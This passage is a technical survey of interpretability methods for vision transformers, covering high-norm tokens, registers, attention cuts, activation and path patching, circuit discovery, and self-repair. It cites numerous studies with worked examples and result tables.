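*Artifacts and Attention Sinks* describes a more direct test on CLIP-L/14. A typical picture has only two or three high-norm tokens, which attract a large share of the attention from all other positions. If they disappear, certain other tokens grow large instead. The experiment replaced both the high-norm tokens and these substitutes, at different depths, with ordinary tokens from nearby.

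Replacing the high-norm tokens before they had grown large made no difference, because others took their place. Replacing both kinds just after the high-norm tokens formed made the model considerably worse at matching pictures with captions. In the final layers, the replacement did no harm. CLIP's ImageNet accuracy rose from 75.96% to 76.26%, and DINOv2's stayed at 78.62%.

By the final layers, then, the class doesn't depend on anything that only these high-norm tokens contain. They may have already passed that information on, or the model may never have needed it. In the middle layers, removing the tokens may do harm because information about the picture is lost. But removal also changes where all other positions attend, which could disturb the model even if the tokens contained nothing about the picture. Replacing a high-norm token with one from another picture would help to separate these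 explanations, because the token would still be large but would carry the wrong content.

In *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens in Vision Transformers*, Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) reached a different view of what the tokens contain. They trained sparse autoencoders, networks that break a vector into a small number of active features, on tokens from layer 8 of DINOv2-small. The features from high-norm tokens mostly represented texture and background, while those from register tokens represented objects and other high-level concepts. Removing the five most active features lowered the similarity to the model's normal patch representations by 0.31% for high-norm tokens and by 48.17% for register tokens.

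This is weak evidence against Darcet and colleagues, who found no high-norm tokens in DINOv2-small. Varma and colleagues selected the 2.37% of patch tokens with the largest norms, which can be done in any model, whether or not those tokens form a separate group. They may have studied ordinary tokens with slightly larger norms than the rest. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) similarly selects the top 2% within each model, so a comparison based on it also needs to check that the norms fall into two groups.

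The large drop for register tokens hardly depended on which features were removed. Removing the five *least* active features lowered the similarity almost as much, by 47.05%. The drop may therefore come from replacing the tokens with the autoencoder's imperfect copies.

### Could high-norm tokens explain the result for DINOv2?

Darcet and colleagues found high-norm tokens in DINOv2-L, among other sizes, and CAAP inserts tokens from the layers where these high-norm tokens form. If one of them carries class information, a group containing it could get the highest score in the map even if the group lies on plain background. Results for the other sizes of DINOv2 fit this explanation reasonably well. CAAP's highest point lay on the object in 57.8% of photographs for the small model and 57.0% for the base model, neither of which has high-norm tokens. For the giant model it was 50.9%, on a smaller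 set of photographs.

But CLIP-L and DeiT3-L have high-norm tokens too, and CAAP finds the object in 74% of photographs with CLIP-L and 83% with DeiT3-L. So these tokens alone can't be enough to draw the highest point away from the object. *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* reports that in CLIP-L they have unusually small value vectors once they have formed. They would then add little to CLS even when it attends to them strongly. It is unknown whether their value vectors are also small in DINOv2-L.

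A simple check would be to look up the norm of the token at each map's highest point. Kumar S and colleagues could do the same for the important tokens outside the box.

### Registers clean up the patches but not the whole problem

Darcet and colleagues also proposed a remedy. When they trained models with register tokens added to the input sequence and discarded at the end, the high-norm patch tokens disappeared. One register was enough to remove the visible artefacts, though most of the experiments used four. With registers, a method that uses DINOv2's patch tokens to find objects without labels improved from 35.3% to 55.4% on one collection of photographs, which suggests that the tokens described their own patches better. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) presents a version that needs no retraining, in which an extra, untrained token receives the high-norm activity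 that would otherwise appear in the patch tokens. Researchers could use this version to repeat a patching experiment on DINOv2-L with and without high-norm patch tokens.

Lappe and Giese warn that in large models with registers, the attention from CLS to the patches is misleading, even though it looks clean and often follows the object. In the last layer of four DINOv2 models with registers, they let CLS attend either only to the patch tokens or only to the registers. The patch tokens alone reproduced the structure of the normal output almost perfectly in the small and base models, but in the giant model the registers alone came closer to it. For one photograph with a clean attention map, the contribution of the patch tokens had a cosine similarity of −0.0092 to the full output, so the two were essentially unrelated.

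A patching map of such a model therefore needs to include the registers as a separate group. If it includes only patch tokens and CLS, the object's tokens may seem to lose influence at some depth without CLS gaining any, because the information has moved to the registers.

### Background tokens that resemble CLS

Information about the object also reaches background tokens with normal norms. In *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) checked whether the final patch token most similar to the final CLS token lay inside the object's box. It did in 42.7% of photographs for a standard ViT and 41.5% for one with registers, so removing the high-norm tokens did not help. The share was only 45.3% for the original DINO model, which has no high-norm tokens. For a ResNet, a convolutional network without attention, they used the average of all positions in place of CLS,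 and the share was 68.4%.

Shi and colleagues then masked patches in the input photograph and ran the model again. They could mask more than half of the patches, starting with those most similar to CLS, without reducing accuracy, which rose by up to 1.2%. When they masked 70% of the patches, starting with the least similar, accuracy fell by up to 60%.

The tokens that look most like the answer are on background patches, whose pixels matter least to the prediction. The evidence for the class comes from the object's pixels, but attention copies some of the resulting class information into background tokens. Masking the background pixels leaves the object's pixels and the background positions in place, so the tokens at those positions can still receive information from the object.

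Limiting attention had the effect expected from this explanation. When Shi and colleagues trained a small ViT in which every layer could attend only within small windows, the most similar token lay on the object in 59.8% of photographs, compared with 50.1% for the normal version. Accuracy fell from 72.3% to 63.9%.

Shi and colleagues describe the behaviour as a shortcut in which the model uses background patches to represent the whole image. Their experiments show that background tokens resemble CLS, but not that CLS gets its information from them. The similarity could also arise if both receive the same information from the object, or if the background tokens copy it from CLS. Testing for actual use would require swapping the background tokens at some middle layer, leaving the object's tokens alone, and seeing whether the predicted class changes with them.

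### When the background carries part of the answer

Background tokens matter when a vision-language model judges the order of objects in a picture. In activation swaps, Cui and colleagues could reliably switch the model's answer only when they included the background around the squares.

Cui and colleagues used probes to see how the information is laid out. They trained the probes only on tokens that covered one of three objects, to predict whether that object was first, second or third in the row. When they applied the same probes to the background tokens, the probes predicted the position of the nearest object, in strips that extended well beyond the objects. This was already the case in the output of the vision encoder, the part of the model that resembles an ordinary ViT.

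They also ran a test on everyday photographs in which the models had confused left and right, or above and below. Strengthening the probe directions in all image tokens at once corrected 40% of Gemma-3-4b's errors and 54% of Qwen2-VL-2B's. Strengthening random directions corrected 10% and 13%.

Unlike an object's position relative to others, its class doesn't depend on the layout, so a classifier may be less likely to spread its answer over the background tokens. But in Cui and colleagues' pictures, the background was empty and its tokens still held information that the model used. Researchers comparing object and background tokens therefore can't assume that a plain patch has an uninformative token.

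## By what route does information move between positions?

Shi and colleagues found background tokens that resemble CLS. Swapping them would show whether the predicted class depends on them, but not where their information goes next. Huang and Chang faced the same limit in their counting model. Swapping an object's tokens in early layers changed the count, so information from those tokens must have reached CLS, but it could have gone there directly or through other patch tokens.

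Only attention moves information between positions in a ViT, so researchers have to intervene on attention to trace the route that information takes. They can cut or limit the attention from one group of positions to another, or change what a single connection carries.

### What an attention cut removes

Take a sequence with only four positions: CLS and three patches that show a goldfish's tail, its fin and some plain water. In one attention head, the token for the tail might receive the update

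$$0.4\,v_{\text{CLS}} + 0.3\,v_{\text{tail}} + 0.2\,v_{\text{fin}} + 0.1\,v_{\text{water}} .$$

Cutting the tail's attention to CLS removes the term $0.4\,v_{\text{CLS}}$. The effect on the other weights depends on the method. Setting the CLS weight to zero after the softmax leaves weights that sum to 0.6, so the whole update shrinks. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), a study of vision-language models, instead sets the attention score to the most negative possible value before the softmax. The softmax then gives CLS a weight of practically zero and scales up the other weights in proportion, so that they sum to 1 again.

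A gentler version caps the attention to CLS at some value $\Omega$. Ma and colleagues share out the excess among the other positions in proportion to their weights:

$$\tilde A_{i,\text{CLS}} = \min(A_{i,\text{CLS}}, \Omega), \qquad \tilde A_{ij} = A_{ij}\,\frac{1-\min(A_{i,\text{CLS}},\Omega)}{1-A_{i,\text{CLS}}} \quad \text{for all other } j .$$

| Attention of the tail's token to | CLS | Tail | Fin | Water | Sum |
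|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Cut without rescaling | 0 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Cut with rescaling | 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 1 |
| Cap at 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 1 |

A cut with rescaling has a side effect. It removes what CLS would have sent, but it also strengthens what every other position sends, by two thirds in this example. A swap of values avoids this. It keeps all the weights and changes only what the chosen connections carry, so the head's output $o_i$ becomes

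$$o_i + \sum_{s \in S} A_{is}\left(v_s^{\text{source}} - v_s\right),$$

where $S$ is the set of positions whose messages the researcher replaces. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* uses this operation too. For the goldfish's tail, it would replace $0.4\,v_{\text{CLS}}$ with 0.4 times the value that CLS has in another image.

Both interventions affect only direct transfer. If the tail's token can't attend to the fin, the water's token can still pick up information about the fin in block 6, and the tail's token can collect it from there in block 7. To prevent this, a cut has to cover whole groups of positions in many blocks.

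### From patch to patch

In *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space* (2023), Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig measured how blocking attention between patch tokens in a ViT-B/32 affects the class information in those tokens. They fed each patch token from the last block to the model's classification head. With normal attention, the correct class ranked first for 60.73% of patch tokens. When they set attention between different patch tokens to zero, so that each could attend only to itself and CLS, the share fell to 0.12%, about what guessing among 1,000 classes would give.

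As Vilas and colleagues describe it, cutting the connections between patch tokens still let information travel from the patches to CLS and back. That route didn't make up for the missing connections, so patch tokens in this model rely on one another to form a representation of the class.

The drop doesn't show that a single patch contains almost no class information. If a patch token spread its attention evenly over all 50 positions, 96% of it would go to the other 48 patches. Vilas and colleagues write that they set these weights to zero, but not whether they rescaled the rest. Without rescaling, only 4% of the usual attention would remain. With rescaling, the weights on CLS and on the token itself would each grow 25-fold. Neither situation occurred in training, so the later blocks may fail because their input is unusual. Murphy's model without attention classified most photographs correctly.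 It averaged the evidence from all patches, which is easier than naming the class from one, but it had also been trained to work that way.

When Vilas and colleagues cut the attention between the patch tokens and CLS, the share of patch tokens that identified the class didn't change. This fits the finding in *Lab Note* that later layers can do without early CLS content.

To find out which patches supply information to the others, researchers used photographs with outlined objects and deleted either the object's tokens or the background's at the input. The percentages are the share of the tokens from which the class could be identified in the last block.

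| Tokens measured | All tokens present | The other group deleted |
|---|---|---|
| On the object | 71.91% | 44.70% |
| On the background | 56.24% | 38.68% |

Information flows both ways between object and background tokens, since each group does worse without the other. But the background tokens kept more than two thirds of their score when no object tokens were left, so they can't have copied the class from object tokens in those runs. The model seems to have learned which surroundings go with which class, such as water with fish, though patches at the edge of the outline may also have contained slivers of the object. So in an ordinary run, the class information in a background token may have come from object tokens through attention, or from the surroundings.

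### From CLS back to the patches

In some larger models, the information CLS sends to the patches matters a great deal. Ma and colleagues studied DINOv2-L, in which a few background tokens develop high norms. In 100 photographs with outlined objects, they selected the background tokens that received more attention from CLS in the last block than any object token did. These tokens had an average norm of 523, about ten times that of the other patch tokens.

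Ma and colleagues then followed the high-norm tokens through the network. The tokens' attention to CLS rose at layer 13 and peaked at 0.40 at layer 15. Their norms rose sharply only around layers 17 and 18, and CLS began to attend strongly to them between layers 18 and 20. The tokens therefore seem to take in information from CLS before their norms grow.

The order of events alone doesn't prove that one causes the other, so Ma and colleagues capped the attention from patch tokens to CLS in every block.

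| Cap on attention to CLS | Norm of the selected tokens | Norm of object tokens | Norm of other background tokens | Attention from CLS to the selected tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 523 | 57 | 54 | 0.286 |
| 0.3 | 354 | 55 | 53 | 0.247 |
| 0.2 | 289 | 55 | 52 | 0.216 |
| 0.1 | 173 | 53 | 50 | 0.139 |
| 0 (complete cut) | 124 | 51 | 49 | 0.115 |

The tighter the cap, the smaller the selected tokens became, while the others hardly changed. The complete cut also reduced attention from CLS to the selected tokens by 60%, although the cap doesn't apply to attention from CLS. This is good evidence that attention to CLS causes much of the growth in DINOv2-L.

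Other tokens probably did not grow large when Ma and colleagues applied the cap. If even 2% of the other background tokens had grown to a norm of 500, the average norm of that group would have risen by about 9, but it fell by 4. This needed checking because Ma and colleagues chose the tokens before applying the cap and kept the same groups throughout, and because other tokens did grow large in CLIP when researchers removed its high-norm tokens.

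The effect varies between models. Ma and colleagues used 500 photographs for DINOv2-g (the giant version) and OpenCLIP-L, with boxes around the objects instead of outlines.

| Model | Attention to CLS starts to rise | Norms start to rise | Norm of the selected tokens without and with a complete cut | Norm of other background tokens after the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-L | Layer 13 | Layers 17–18 | 523 → 124 | 49 |
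| DINOv2-g | Layer 12 | Layer 17 | 478 → 53 | 50 |
| OpenCLIP-L | Layer 8 | Layer 10 | 109 → 89 | 24 |

Cutting direct attention to CLS made the selected tokens in DINOv2-g almost as small as ordinary ones. In OpenCLIP-L, the selected tokens shrank by only 18% and remained nearly four times as large as the other background tokens, so most of their size in that model must come from something else.

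The norm is also an imperfect measure of how much patch tokens take from CLS. Ma and colleagues used OpenCLIP-L's patch tokens to label the regions of photographs, and the complete cut raised the score on one standard dataset from 33.4 to 40.5. The patch tokens represented their own patches better, even though the norms of the high-norm tokens had barely fallen. The cut also raised the share of photographs in which a method located an object from the patch tokens, from 52.4% to 62.1% for DINOv2-g and from 60.1% to 61.7% for DINOv2-L.

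Ma and colleagues support their account with a simplified model that has no MLPs or normalisation. Let $\rho_\ell$ be the largest distance between any patch vector and the CLS vector at layer $\ell$, divided by the length of the CLS vector. If every patch gives CLS at least a share $\varepsilon$ of its attention in every layer, then

$$\rho_{\ell+1} \le \left(1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\right)\rho_\ell .$$

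With $\varepsilon = 0.4$, the relative distance shrinks by at least a fifth per layer, so at most a third of it is left after five layers. The proof assumes that CLS receives only a copy of itself from attention, so its vector doubles at each layer and never changes direction. This assumption is strange because CLS is meant to collect information from the patches. The model shows how repeated attention to CLS can make patch tokens resemble it, but, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't explain why only certain patches grow, or why they grow so much.

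The cap also can't show what the patch tokens receive from CLS, because it removes everything CLS sends, including anything that is the same for every photograph, and strengthens the links between patches. Swapping in the CLS value from another photograph would be more informative. If the high-norm tokens still formed as usual, their growth wouldn't depend on information from CLS about the particular photograph.

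### Why a cut from CLS can matter in one model and not in another

Vilas and colleagues saw no effect when they cut the links between patches and CLS, while Ma and colleagues saw a large one. The results are compatible, mainly because the studies measured different things. Vilas and colleagues counted how many patch tokens identify the class. If patches can get the class from one another, also getting it from CLS doesn't change that count. Ma and colleagues measured the size of a few unusual tokens and how well patch tokens describe their own squares of the image. Information from CLS can change both measurements without adding anything patch tokens need to identify the class.

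High-norm tokens are also rare, making up 2.37% of patch tokens in Darcet and colleagues' count. Even if a cut completely erased the class from a group that small, the share that Vilas and colleagues measured would fall by at most 2.4 percentage points.

The models also differ. The ViT-B/32 has 12 blocks and was trained with class labels, whereas DINOv2-L has 24 and was trained without them. It is unknown whether that ViT-B/32 has high-norm tokens. Measuring both norms and class identification in the same model, under the same cut, would show how much of the difference comes from the models.

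### From the patches to CLS

When the classifier reads from CLS, information about the image has to move from the patches to CLS, so we would learn nothing new by stopping this transfer in every block. It is more useful to find out what information each patch sends and which heads carry it.

Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TraceCLIP*, split the attention update that CLS receives into one term per patch. Because attention only adds things up, the split is exact. Patch $j$ contributes

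$$\sum_{n} A^{(n)}_{\text{CLS},j}\, W^{(n)}_{OV}\, \mathrm{LN}(h_j),$$

where $n$ runs over the heads and $W^{(n)}_{OV}$ is the matrix that turns a normalised vector into what head $n$ adds to the stream. Liu and colleagues converted each term into the format in which CLIP compares images with text, and checked which category name it matched best.

This test used everyday photographs with boxes around the objects. For a CLIP ViT-B/16, the average of the terms from a box matched the right category for 43.1% of objects, compared with 11.3% for the final patch tokens. The single best-matching patch lay inside the object's box in 65.7% of cases, compared with 19.9% for the final patch tokens. Over the last four blocks, the share of objects matched to the right category rose from 7.9% to 25.5%, 37.0% and 43.1%. So what the patches send to CLS late in this network describes the objects they lie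 on much better than the final patch tokens do.

The comparison favours the terms, partly because CLIP's training acts on what enters CLS and not on the patch tokens that leave the last block. The older content of a patch's residual stream also makes newly arrived information harder to read. What the last attention step added at the patch positions matched the right category for 35.7% of objects, but only 15.1% matched once the model had added it to the existing streams.

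Liu and colleagues only read these terms, but swapping the output of a single head at the CLS position shows whether the answer depends on it. In a demonstration of Prisma, a software library for vision models, swapping the output of head 4 in layer 11 changed a ViT's answer from "tabby cat" to "Border collie". Layer 11 is the last block because Prisma counts from zero. In a ViT-B/32, the head's output at CLS is 64 numbers. The attention pattern showed that CLS was collecting information from the patches on the cat's ears and face.

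This swap is much narrower than replacing the CLS vector. It doesn't change what earlier blocks wrote to CLS or the output of the other 11 heads in the block. The change in the answer must therefore come from what this head collected for CLS in that one attention step.

This is still only one example, and a flipped answer is a poor measure of the effect's size. Suppose the cat's logit led the dog's by 0.5 in the target run, and the dog's led by 7.5 in the source run. A head that closed 7% of this 8-point gap would shift the difference by 0.56, enough to flip the answer, even if dozens of other heads contributed just as much. If the cat had led by 4, the same shift would not have flipped the answer. A recovery score averaged over many pairs would show whether the head regularly helps to distinguish cats from dogs.

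Studies that tested every head have mostly found small effects. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) ablated the 144 heads of a CLIP ViT-B one at a time and measured how well the model matched images with text. Removing some heads improved the score by up to 1.2%. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) tested vision-language models on judging how objects lie relative to each other. Swapping one head of the image encoder at all image positions recovered at most 0.025 in two models and 0.05 in a third, while swapping the encoder's entire output recovered 0.98 to 1.0. The information passed through the encoder, but no single head carried much of it.

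### Heads that carry written words to CLS

Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, found a clearer division of labour in OpenCLIP, and tested it on many images. They studied typographic attacks, in which someone writes a word such as "banana" on a photograph of something else, and the model classifies the word instead of the object. Probes on CLS could hardly identify the written word in the first half of the network, but their accuracy rose sharply in the second half, to over 99% at the end, whereas information about the object built up gradually.

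Hufe and colleagues looked for the heads responsible by placing text at the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measuring the share of each head's CLS-to-patch attention that fell on the text. A few heads stood out, all in the second half of the model. They then switched off heads in order of this share, setting each head's output to zero only at the CLS position so that the patch tokens still received what they normally would. They kept a head switched off if this made the model more accurate on photographs with misleading text, and stopped before accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by a full percentage point.

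Hufe and colleagues switched off at most 10.1% of the attention heads in five models of different sizes. Accuracy rose by 17 to 22 percentage points on photographs to which they had added text, and by 9 to 31 points on three collections of photographs with real writing in them, which they hadn't used to choose the heads. On ordinary photographs from the same 100 classes, accuracy changed by less than a point.

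They also adjusted the attention directly, fixing how much CLS attended to itself in the selected heads and rescaling its attention to the patches to make up the rest. The more CLS attended to itself, the less the written word influenced the answer. The heads seem to use this mechanism without intervention too. In the smallest model, the highest-scoring head attended more to the patches when a picture contained text and more to CLS when it didn't.

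This is stronger evidence for a route than the cat-and-dog swap because the effect holds over thousands of images and several models, and the intervention removes only the transfer to CLS. Hufe and colleagues note that the patch tokens still contain the written word, so a system that also uses those tokens may remain vulnerable.

### Do Vi-CD's connections distinguish positions?

A head's output goes to many later components, so swapping it changes the input of all of them. Path patching changes only one connection. As *HydraHead* (2026) explains, the researcher runs the model on the corrupted input and records the output that one head passes to a particular later head. The researcher then runs the model on the clean input and substitutes the recorded output for that later head only, while every other component receives the clean version.

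Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, search for all the connections that matter for one class. Their method, Vi-CD, treats a ViT as a network of attention heads and MLPs. Every component receives the sum of what earlier components have written to the residual stream, so the researcher can choose for each connection whether it carries the clean or the corrupted contribution:

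$$\text{input to } v = \sum_{u}\left[\, i_{uv}\, r_u(\text{clean}) + (1 - i_{uv})\, r_u(\text{corrupted}) \right].$$

Here $r_u$ is what component $u$ writes, and $i_{uv}$ is 1 if the connection from $u$ to $v$ stays clean and 0 otherwise. For each class, Żukowska and colleagues took 128 photographs that the model classified correctly and made corrupted versions by using software to replace the object with plausible background. Vi-CD switches each connection in turn to its corrupted contribution and leaves it corrupted if the logit difference barely changes. The connections that remain clean form the circuit for that class.

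In a ViT-B, fewer than 10% of the connections were enough for nearly perfect accuracy on the target class. The best competing method, which estimates effects from gradients, needed about ten times as many connections to match that accuracy. A simpler gradient method was hardly better than choosing connections at random, which is another reason not to rely on gradient approximations for a final result.

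The 10% figure means that only a tenth of the connections need to carry information about the object. The model still uses the other 90%, which carry everything that the two versions of the photograph share, including the background. Accuracy on one class is also a lenient test, since a circuit that labelled every picture "zebra" would score 100% on zebras. Żukowska and colleagues partly address this by combining the circuits of two classes and using them to tell the classes apart.

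Different samples of photographs gave somewhat different circuits for the same class. The overlap, the number of shared connections divided by the number that appear in at least one of the two circuits, was 0.6 to 0.8. For two circuits of equal size, this means that 75 to 89% of the connections in one also appear in the other. Żukowska and colleagues suggest that the model has several partly overlapping ways to do the same thing.

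Vi-CD's circuits don't show how information moves between positions. Each head or MLP is a single node, so a connection carries that component's output at all positions, including CLS and the patches. The connection doesn't move information between positions, so what the component wrote at position 17 arrives at position 17. Information moves between positions inside the attention heads, which the method doesn't divide any further.

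Separating the positions would take a lot of computation. A model with 12 blocks of 12 heads has 2,041 connections of the kinds Vi-CD allows. Splitting every connection by position in a ViT-B/32 would produce about 94,000, and Vi-CD has to test each at least once. Distinguishing only CLS, object and background would keep the number below 6,000. Researchers would also have to split the attention inside each head by the same three groups.

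Żukowska and colleagues also used their circuits to defend against typographic attacks. They removed the component of the activations that text on the image had added, at every position along the circuit. With large text, accuracy on the attacked photographs rose from 34.7% to 50.0%, while accuracy on clean ones fell from 57.0% to 55.8%. The intervention worked even in early layers, whereas Hufe and colleagues found their text heads only in the second half of the network. Both results make sense if information about the written word forms in the patch tokens and moves to CLS later. Intervening at all positions can then remove this information before it reaches CLS, while intervening only on CLS can't affect it until it arrives there.

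### Models that learn with limited attention

All of these experiments interfere with a finished model, which may then behave in ways it never would otherwise. Murphy avoided this problem by limiting communication during training. He used ViT-Tiny, a model with 12 blocks of three heads, and averaged the patch tokens for the readout. Every head had to pass its update through a bottleneck, a small network that encodes the update as a noisy message and decodes it again before adding it to the residual stream. The training loss was

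$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \beta \sum \mathrm{KL},$$

where KL measures how far each message departs from a standard one that says nothing about the image. The larger $\beta$ is, the more the model pays for every bit of information that a head transmits.

Murphy trained a series of models between no attention, which reached 69.2% accuracy, and ordinary attention, which reached 78.2%. Only about one nat (1.44 bits) of communication for every ten patches raised accuracy by one to two percentage points, and about one nat per patch raised it by roughly two more. Without attention, the patches of a single photograph often favoured more than 50 different classes between them, and they agreed more as communication increased.

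With the highest penalty on transmission, only one of the 36 heads, in the last block, still transmitted anything. Murphy noticed that it responded mostly to patches in a repeated pattern. To check this, he copied a patch to 4, 16 and 64 other places in the photograph. The head's message shifted further with each increase, and the head attended to the copies. Models trained from two other random starting points also developed such a head.

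Repetition may not be the most important information that patches exchange in an ordinary ViT. It may be the useful information that takes the fewest bits to send, which matters in these models because their training penalized every bit. Ordinary training has no such penalty. With $\beta = 4$, four heads were active, and with $\beta = 1$, 14 were. Both models had a head similar to the repetition head, but the resemblance was weaker, and few of their other heads closely matched each other. These models also differ from an ordinary ViT in using an average readout, so information never has to reach a CLS token.

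CaiT, which keeps CLS out of the early blocks, was likewise trained with restricted communication. Ma and colleagues instead cut the attention from patch tokens to CLS in trained models, then trained them a little further with a penalty on unusually high attention to CLS. In OpenCLIP-L, the score for labelling image regions rose from 40.5 with the cut alone to 45.1 with the extra training. That training may have helped in other ways, but the gain suggests that cutting a connection in a trained model understates how well the model could do without it.

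## What can a patching map not show?

Like attention cuts, maps made by swapping vectors can mislead, and a misleading map looks just as tidy as a sound one.

### Does the information stay where the swap works?

Suppose that restoring the patch tokens on a goldfish scores 0.8 after every block from 1 to 8. These scores show that the remaining blocks can get the answer from the inserted vectors, but they don't establish that the vectors encode the class at all eight blocks. The vectors might encode orange scales after block 1 and "fish" after block 5, and the map would look the same.

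Sanghavi (2026), in *From Edges to Depth*, followed a single piece of information more closely, namely how far away the surface in each patch is. The model was a ViT-B/16 trained only to classify photographs. At each layer, Sanghavi trained a linear probe to predict this distance from a patch token. The probe's weights define one direction $\hat w_L$ among the vector's 768 dimensions. For 20 pairs of photographs with very different distances, Sanghavi swapped only the component along that direction:

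$$h_t \leftarrow h_t + \big((h_s - h_t)\cdot \hat w_L\big)\,\hat w_L .$$

The other 767 dimensions kept their values from the target run. The table shows how far the predictions of later probes moved towards the source image, where 1 is the effect at the layer of the swap.

| Swap at layer | One layer later | Two layers later | At layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
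| 8 | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| 11 | 0.48 | – | 0.48 |

Sanghavi argues that the effect would stay near 1 if the model simply carried the distance along in the residual stream. The decay suggests that later blocks partly overwrite the swapped value and recompute the distance from the rest of the vector. Swapping the whole vector would hide this, because it also replaces everything the later blocks could use to recompute the distance.

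Part of the decay may arise simply because each layer has its own probe. The inserted change remains in the stream unless a later block cancels it, but a probe that measures a different direction would detect only some of that change, even if the block in between didn't alter it. Applying the probe from the swapped layer to all later layers would show how much of the decay comes from this. Sanghavi also notes that the experiment measures probe outputs, so it doesn't show that the model uses distance for classification.

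Maps used to trace a mistake need similar care. In *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer*, Dai, Wang and Xie (2026) gave vision-language models selection puzzles that they solved until one item in the picture changed. On the smallest puzzles, restoring the clean vectors at all prompt positions in Qwen2.5-VL-3B corrected 96% of the failures at block 0, 88% at block 24 and 3% at block 27. These rates show how late a correction can still help, but not which block made the mistake, because clean vectors at block 0 also prevent errors that would have arisen at any later block.

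Patching can also have no effect even when the information is present, as Huang and Chang's CLS swaps showed. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) found the same thing in a much larger model.

### When either of two tokens is enough

We can use a toy model to explain exactly why restoring and removing gave opposite results in the example of two goldfish in one bowl. Let $a$ and $b$ be two patch tokens, each with the value 1 if it holds evidence of a fish and 0 if it doesn't. Both are 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. The goldfish score depends on how the model combines them.

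| Goldfish score | Score after restoring $a$ alone | Loss from removing $a$ alone | Loss from removing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\max(a,b)$: either is enough | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $(a+b)/2$: they add up | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| $\min(a,b)$: both are necessary | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With the first rule, restoring one token does everything and removing one does nothing. Removing both exposes the redundancy, and the interaction measures it:

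$$I = L(a,b) - L(a) - L(b),$$

where $L$ is the loss from removing the tokens in brackets. $I$ is 1 if either token is enough, 0 if they add up and −1 if both are necessary. A ViT-B/32 has 1,176 pairs of patch tokens at each depth, so testing them all is feasible for a few images.

### Do vision transformers repair themselves?

In the toy model, both tokens always contribute, whereas in self-repair, a later component changes its behaviour because an earlier one is missing. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes this in language models. After one attention layer was ablated, a later one contributed more to the answer than it does in the intact model.

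*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures self-repair for individual heads. In an invented example, a head adds 1.0 directly to the correct logit, but removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.3, so other components have made up 0.7. Self-repair occurred in several model families and sizes, but it was imperfect.

The closest test in vision is in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026). MambaVision is an image classifier that combines attention layers with Mamba layers, which pass information along the sequence of patches in a different way. Kousar and Zia removed layers by replacing each layer's output with its average, then measured accuracy on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. In the smallest model, removing the six attention layers one at a time lowered accuracy by about 0.5 percentage points each, which adds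 up to about 3 points. Removing all six at once lowered it by 20.6 points. Across three model sizes and both types of layer, the joint loss was 3.7 to 8.4 times the sum of the single losses.

Accuracy can produce such a pattern without any redundancy or repair, because a prediction changes only once the right class loses its lead. If six layers each add 1 to the right class's logit and its lead over the next class is 4, removing one layer leaves the prediction unchanged and removing all six reverses it, even though the contributions just add up. As a control, Kousar and Zia disturbed the same layers by the same amount, but shuffled the numbers in each change so that it no longer matched what the layer had computed. Even when the shuffled changes stayed aligned across layers, the joint loss was only 1.4 to 2.5 times the sum of the separate losses. The same threshold applies to these runs,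 so it probably doesn't explain the whole effect.

The layers in MambaVision therefore seem able to compensate for one another, but it is unclear whether they do so by self-repair or because they always supply overlapping information. For DeiT-Small, a plain ViT, Kousar and Zia report the effects of removing single layers. It seems to be an open question whether plain vision transformers repair themselves. CLS recovers after an early shuffle, which looks like repair but could happen even if the later blocks wrote exactly what they do in an ordinary run. One could test for repair directly by disturbing CLS after block 8 and checking whether blocks 9 to 12 then add more evidence for the right class than usual.

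### A route the model can use but normally doesn't

A model can also have a backup route for the same information. In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) asked whether the last prompt token, which produces the answer, gets visual information directly from the image tokens or through the text of the question. They tested object recognition in Qwen3-VL-4B in three ways.

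| Intervention | Result on artificial pictures | Result on photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Swap all text tokens with those from a run on another picture | Answer follows the image tokens in 100% of cases | 97% |
| Cut the last token's attention to the image tokens | Accuracy unchanged | Accuracy up 1.4 points |
| Replace the picture with noise, but keep the text tokens from the run on the real picture | 100% correct | 82% correct |

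The swap shows that the model normally relies on the direct route, though from the cut alone we would conclude that this route doesn't matter. When the cut blocks it, visual information can still arrive through the text tokens. The third test shows that these tokens contain enough of that information for the model to name the object.

A ViT could behave the same way. If cutting the attention from CLS to the fish tokens doesn't change the answer, CLS may have gotten the information about the fish from the water tokens instead. That wouldn't show that CLS normally gets it from there.

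### States that no photograph produces

In an ordinary run on the goldfish photograph, attention can spread information about the fish to other tokens in each of the first six blocks. When a researcher copies only the fish's tokens after block 6 into the run on the empty bowl, the surrounding tokens contain none of that information. The next block therefore receives a combination of vectors that may not arise from any photograph.

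*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that many kinds of intervention push a network outside its usual range of states. This can be harmless, but it can also activate circuits unused in ordinary runs and make a wrong explanation look right. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) cites evidence that patching estimates include interaction effects, which grow with the distance between the original and inserted activations. Both are reasons to patch between two versions of one photograph rather than between two unrelated photographs.

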